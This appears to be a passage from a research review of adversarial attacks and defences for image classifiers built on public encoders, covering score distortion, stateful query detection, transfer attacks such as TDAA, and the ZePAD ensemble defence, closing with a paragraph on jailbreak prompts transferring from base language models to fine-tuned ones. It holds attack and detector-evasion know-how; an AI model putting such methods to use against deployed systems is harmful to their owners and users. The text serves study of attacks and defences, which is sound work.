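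Returning only labels blocks attacks that need probabilities, including the Model Mimic Attack as published. A provider whose customers need scores can distort them instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, keep the label but change the predicted class's score so that its lead over the runner-up misleads an attacker. Their method divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the reported lead rises when the true lead falls. With their settings, a true lead of 5 is reported as 0.3, and a true lead of 2 as 3.2. An attacker who had lowered the true lead from 5 to 2 would think the image was now further from fooling the model and discard it.

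Fu and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The attacker used Square Attack, a random search guided by the network's scores, with up to 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The table shows the network's accuracy after the attack and includes AAA-linear, an earlier defence of the same kind, for comparison.

| Attacker's strategy | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
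|---|---|---|---|
| Keep changes that lower the reported lead | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when progress stops | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse result | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

An attacker would choose whichever strategy worked best, so the defences should be compared by the lowest accuracy in each column, which is 1.6% without a defence, 22.2% with AAA-linear and 60.9% with the new method. The 60.9% may still overstate the new method's robustness. The strategy that produced it is generally weak, leaving even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, and an adaptive attacker might find a better one.

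A more basic limitation is that the defence changes only the scores. Fu and colleagues say that it neither helps nor hurts against label-only attacks. An attacker could switch to DPAttack, which fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image within 3,000 queries under the same limit on image changes. A provider whose customers don't need scores would get similar protection by returning only labels, without reporting false confidence scores.

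### Detecting a search

Query attacks usually send many similar images, which a provider can look for. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe a system that first groups similar queries by comparing patches of each new image with patches of earlier ones. It then checks whether the probability of the first predicted class follows a trend over the sequence. In an attack, the probabilities tend to drift because each query depends on earlier answers. They should vary without much of a pattern when the similar images are harmless, such as frames from a security camera.

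They tested the system on five attacks, including the Boundary Attack, by hiding the first 50 queries of each attack sequence among ordinary images and camera frames. On ImageNet, the average detection rate rounded to 100%, and the false-positive rate was 6%. With its default settings, an earlier detector called Blacklight had a detection rate of 91% and a false-positive rate of 42%, mostly because it flagged the camera frames.

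The paper defines the 6% false-positive rate in two ways, so the burden of false alarms is unclear. If 6% of harmless queries raise an alarm, a service with a million harmless queries a day would have 60,000 false alarms. If 6% of alarms are false, the burden would be much lighter. Many services would probably have fewer false alarms than the test did, because it contained an unusually large share of similar camera frames.

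The system took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. At least half of DPAttack's successes in the 1,000-query test took 36 queries or fewer, so many attacks might finish before the system detects them. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test DPAttack, which might be easier or harder to detect than the attacks they tested. Liu and colleagues report that a randomised version of DPAttack avoided Blacklight completely. Comparing queries across all accounts, instead of within each one, makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it among accounts, but the provider then has to store and search far more data.

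Attacks that run mostly on a surrogate give a detector fewer queries to examine. On CIFAR-10, the Model Mimic Attack with the small student sent about 33 queries on average, and some of those were unrelated images used to train the first student. Lee and colleagues' system needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run its second check, so it might catch this attack only near the end. Pradhan and colleagues' student needs no queries to the provider during the search, so the provider receives one altered image with no similar ones before it.

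## Students fine-tuned from today's public encoders

Wang and colleagues tested their feature-matching attack in 2018 on students of VGG-Face and similar networks, which had learned from labelled images. Many developers now start instead from a public encoder, or backbone, which turns an image into a list of features. Recent encoders often learn by self-supervision, solving tasks that need no labels, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. The developer adds a small classifier, called a head, and trains it on their own images, either leaving the encoder frozen or tuning its weights as well. The public encoder is then the teacher of the finished classifier, the private student.

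These students are fine-tuned rather than distilled, and unlike Renofeation's students, they start with their teacher's weights. The results therefore show how weaknesses pass on through copied weights, but not how much a distilled student would inherit. The experiments also don't test similarity unpairing, the neuron-distance defence or Renofeation on the newer encoders.

### 352 students from 21 encoders

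The largest study is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), which is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024). It uses 21 encoders, including AlexNets, ResNets and two vision transformers, pre-trained with nine self-supervised methods. The newest encoders date from 2021, so the study updates the older results but does not cover the latest encoders.

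Each encoder has 16 students, one for each combination of four image datasets, a head of one or three layers, and a frozen or fully tuned encoder. That makes 336 students, and the other 16 seem to come from an extra experiment on one encoder. Each student served as the target, with the other students of the same encoder as surrogates. The study reports about 20,000 comparisons, but 16 students form only 240 ordered pairs per encoder, or 5,040 in all, so the total must include several attacks on each pair.

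The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, of adversarial examples made on one student and tested on a sibling, for some of the encoders.

| Encoder and pre-training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small, DINO | 49.5 | 64.8 | 27.2 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (800 epochs) | 50.2 | 67.9 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.6 | 65.9 | 30.3 | 44.1 |
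| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.4 | 85.1 | 26.6 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-50, colourisation (ImageNet-1K) | 89.9 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 50.1 |

These figures count every altered image that the target gets wrong, including any it misclassified before the attack. A student that guessed at random would get 90% of images wrong on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. For all five encoders pre-trained by colouring in grey images, the results are within about two points of those rates, so their students may simply have been poor classifiers.

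The averages also hide the most important difference, which is between targets whose owners trained only the head and those whose owners tuned the whole encoder. Examples made on siblings worked almost as well as a white-box attack on the first group but much less well on the second, where knowing more about the target hardly helped. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results, where the targeted attack almost never worked on the student with no frozen layers. Overall, attacks weakened most when the surrogate was tuned differently from the target, less when it used a different dataset, and least when its head had a different number of layers.

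### What the encoder's weights are worth

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the public encoder E alone. It applies PGD to increase

$$L = 1 - \cos\big(E(x),\,E(x')\big)$$

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. At the original image the cosine is 1 and the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient there is zero. The attack gets round this by starting from a small random change. It needs no labels and no head. Unlike the feature-matching attack, it has no target image and only pushes the features away from where they began.

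This attack transferred better than examples from nearly all the sibling surrogates and came close to white-box performance. A likely reason is that a sibling's gradient depends on its own head and classes, while a large change in the features can disrupt any head's predictions. The attack also beat Square Attack, which the study calls a strong black-box baseline. But Square Attack had only ten queries per image, far fewer than it needed on average in Lukyanov and colleagues' comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that access to the encoder helps an attacker more than a realistic number of queries would.

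Its best-known finding is that having the encoder's weights is about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target. The evidence comes from one encoder, a ResNet-50 pre-trained with SwAV. The researchers trained a second set of students with the same datasets, heads and tuning as the first, changing only the batch size, and used each as a surrogate to attack its counterpart in the first set. On average, attacks using the encoder alone did at least as well as attacks using these surrogates.

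However, both twins started from the same encoder, so the attacker who supposedly knew everything except the weights was missing only the changes made to them during fine-tuning. The experiment supports the claim that knowing the training recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the encoder, but it didn't test one who knows the recipe and has a different encoder. Keeping the dataset and training settings secret therefore gives a student's owner little protection once an attacker knows which encoder the student came from.

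### Steering every image to one class

An attack published in May 2026 shows that an attacker can also choose the student's wrong answer without knowing its task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, call the method TDAA. The attacker picks one picture, the "threat image" x_t, and trains a generator G, a network that produces a different small change for each input image. The generator learns to minimise

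$$L = \alpha\,\|E(x+G(x)) - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

The first term brings the altered image's features close to the threat image's, and the second keeps the change small. The student should then give every altered image the same label it gives the threat image. The main tests used α = 2.

The goal is similar to that of the 2018 attack, but a trained generator needs only one pass per image instead of a separate optimisation for each pair. The generator makes a different change for each image. When Lei and colleagues replaced it with a single change shared by all images, average success on three tasks fell from over 99.9% to 34.94%, 76.08% and 9.13%.

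The main experiment used ten ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and students that kept the encoder frozen. The attacker trained the generator on one dataset and attacked students trained on the same dataset or another. The table averages targeted attack success over the ten encoders, with adversarial examples made on each public encoder and tested on its student.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 student | STL-10 student | Animals-10 student |
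|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL-10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animals-10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

Each task has ten classes, so roughly 10% of images would count as successes without any attack. The lowest average success rate was 60.83%, with rates ranging from 21.20% for one encoder to 98.25% for another. The attack also worked on students of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions, with success rates between 67.67% and 100%.

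The method clips each perturbation to a fixed limit, but the paper doesn't give its value, which weakens this evidence. When the researchers removed the term that keeps changes small, the altered images were visibly different from the originals. A tight limit would have prevented that, so the limit was probably loose, and the success rates aren't directly comparable with those of attacks held to a stated limit.

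Hiding which encoder a student uses gives only partial protection. Lei and colleagues trained generators on four of the encoders and tested each on students of the others. Average success rates ranged from 56% to 81%, while rates for individual pairs ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%. All these encoders had the same architecture and pre-training images, which probably helped the attack transfer.

### Fine-tuning as a defence

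Lei and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder along with the head gave students almost no protection. They fine-tuned six of the encoders on STL-10, and the attack made on the public versions still had an average success rate of 97%. Its average was above 99% against five of the six students. The exception was the student of the ReSSL encoder, where success fell from 98.93% to 70.65% when the attacker's generator was trained on CIFAR-10 images.

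This seems to contradict the backbone study, in which full tuning greatly weakened attacks from siblings. One difference is the task. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, on which all these encoders had been pre-trained, so they needed little change. Lei and colleagues also suggest that the weights barely moved, though they give no measurements. Zhang and colleagues' earlier comparison of weights before and after fine-tuning makes this explanation plausible. Another difference is that TDAA targets the features, while most of the sibling attacks targeted a classifier's output.

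The choice of encoders may also have helped the attacker. When the six encoders were frozen, attacks on each had succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on STL-10. The fine-tuning test left out W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two encoders that had been hardest to attack on that task. An owner therefore can't conclude from this test that fine-tuning is useless, particularly for a task far from the encoder's original data.

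Under the paper's threat model, the attack is also expected to survive common defences, but none of the experiments tests a defence. The only evidence that the attack persists comes from fine-tuning.

### Combining encoders instead of separating them

Three of the attack's six authors had published a defence in February 2026. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) claim that their method, ZePAD, makes students robust without reducing clean accuracy. It replaces the single encoder with three. Two are public encoders, pre-trained with different self-supervised methods, that the owner fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The owner trains the third from scratch on clean local images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of the three heads' probabilities.

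The weights depend on confidence. If m is the highest probability that one head gives to any class, that head's score is

$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

and its weight is its score divided by the sum of all three. Suppose an attacked image leaves the two hardened encoders 90% and 80% confident and the clean one 50% confident. Their weights are then about 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, so the clean encoder has little influence. The idea is that each encoder will be most confident on the kind of image it trained on.

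ZePAD doesn't rely on moving a student away from its public encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights, but the loss doesn't reward difference from the original. One term is even meant to preserve what the encoder had learned, by keeping the distances between attacked images' features similar to those between clean images' features. In this respect ZePAD is closer to Wu and colleagues' differentiators, which add other models to check the student, than to similarity unpairing.

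In an ablation test on one encoder and the Animals-10 task, the undefended student classified 35.46% of adversarial images correctly. Combining three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. The confidence formula contributed less. On CIFAR-10, using it to weight the three heads gave 77.74% robust accuracy, compared with 75.84% for a plain average.

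The main tests used AdvEncoder, an untargeted attack that changes each pixel by at most 10/255. The attacker used the public encoder to make the adversarial examples, and the researchers tested them on the student. The table shows averages over eleven encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Task | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ZePAD | Robust accuracy, undefended | Robust accuracy, ZePAD |
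|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL-10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| Animals-10 | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% |
| GTSRB | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% |
| SVHN | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

The large gains in clean accuracy are less surprising given that ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the task's own images, while the undefended student relies on one pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The locally trained encoder should help greatly with house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A fairer comparison would give the undefended student a locally trained encoder as well.

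ZePAD sometimes lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 96.22% to 92.39% on CIFAR-10 with an encoder called SupCon. ZePAD is meant to need only one round of adversarial fine-tuning for many tasks. When the owner fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and then moved to the other five tasks, robust accuracy ranged from 51.34% to 73.94%. These results are still well above those of the undefended students, but mostly lower than those in the table.

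The method takes modest extra time and memory to run. Classifying 256 images took about a third longer, 0.0714 seconds instead of 0.0542, and memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. Training takes more computation because there are three encoders to prepare. Lei and colleagues argue that the method saves computation overall when the owner has more than three tasks, compared with methods that repeat adversarial training for each one.

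### Attacks on the whole system

In ZePAD's strongest test, which the paper calls white-box, the attacker has both public encoders but not the locally trained one. Average robust accuracy ranged from 52.35% to 89.10% across the six tasks, with a low of 30.75% for one pair of encoders on ImageNet20. On four of the tasks, the average was higher than in the main tests, although the attacker knew more. This suggests that the attack made poor use of the extra knowledge, but it isn't proof, because the pairs of encoders differed between the tests.

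An attacker with white-box access in the usual sense would have all three tuned encoders and their heads, and would compute gradients through the weighted average. The paper reports no such attack and no query attack. Its other four attacks also targeted the public encoders, not the combined system.

An adaptive attacker might exploit the confidence formula. The locally trained encoder has had no adversarial training, so an attacker may be able to make it completely confident in a wrong class. If the hardened encoders were only 50% confident, the local encoder would get 82% of the weight and decide the answer. If both were still 90% confident in the right class, it would get 43%, which wouldn't be enough. The attacker would therefore have to weaken the hardened encoders too, and we would need a direct test to learn how difficult that is. An attacker with queries could instead search for a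 wrong label directly.

### Language models

Language models that companies fine-tune from a public base model can inherit weaknesses in a similar way. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found prompts that get several public base models to produce content they should refuse, then tested those prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each base. Prompts found on a model's own base carried over better than prompts found on unrelated bases, so fine-tuning did not remove all of the inherited weakness. The gradient account of transfer doesn't directly predict how well these attacks carry over, because it assumes a small step, and a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount as a pixel in an image can.
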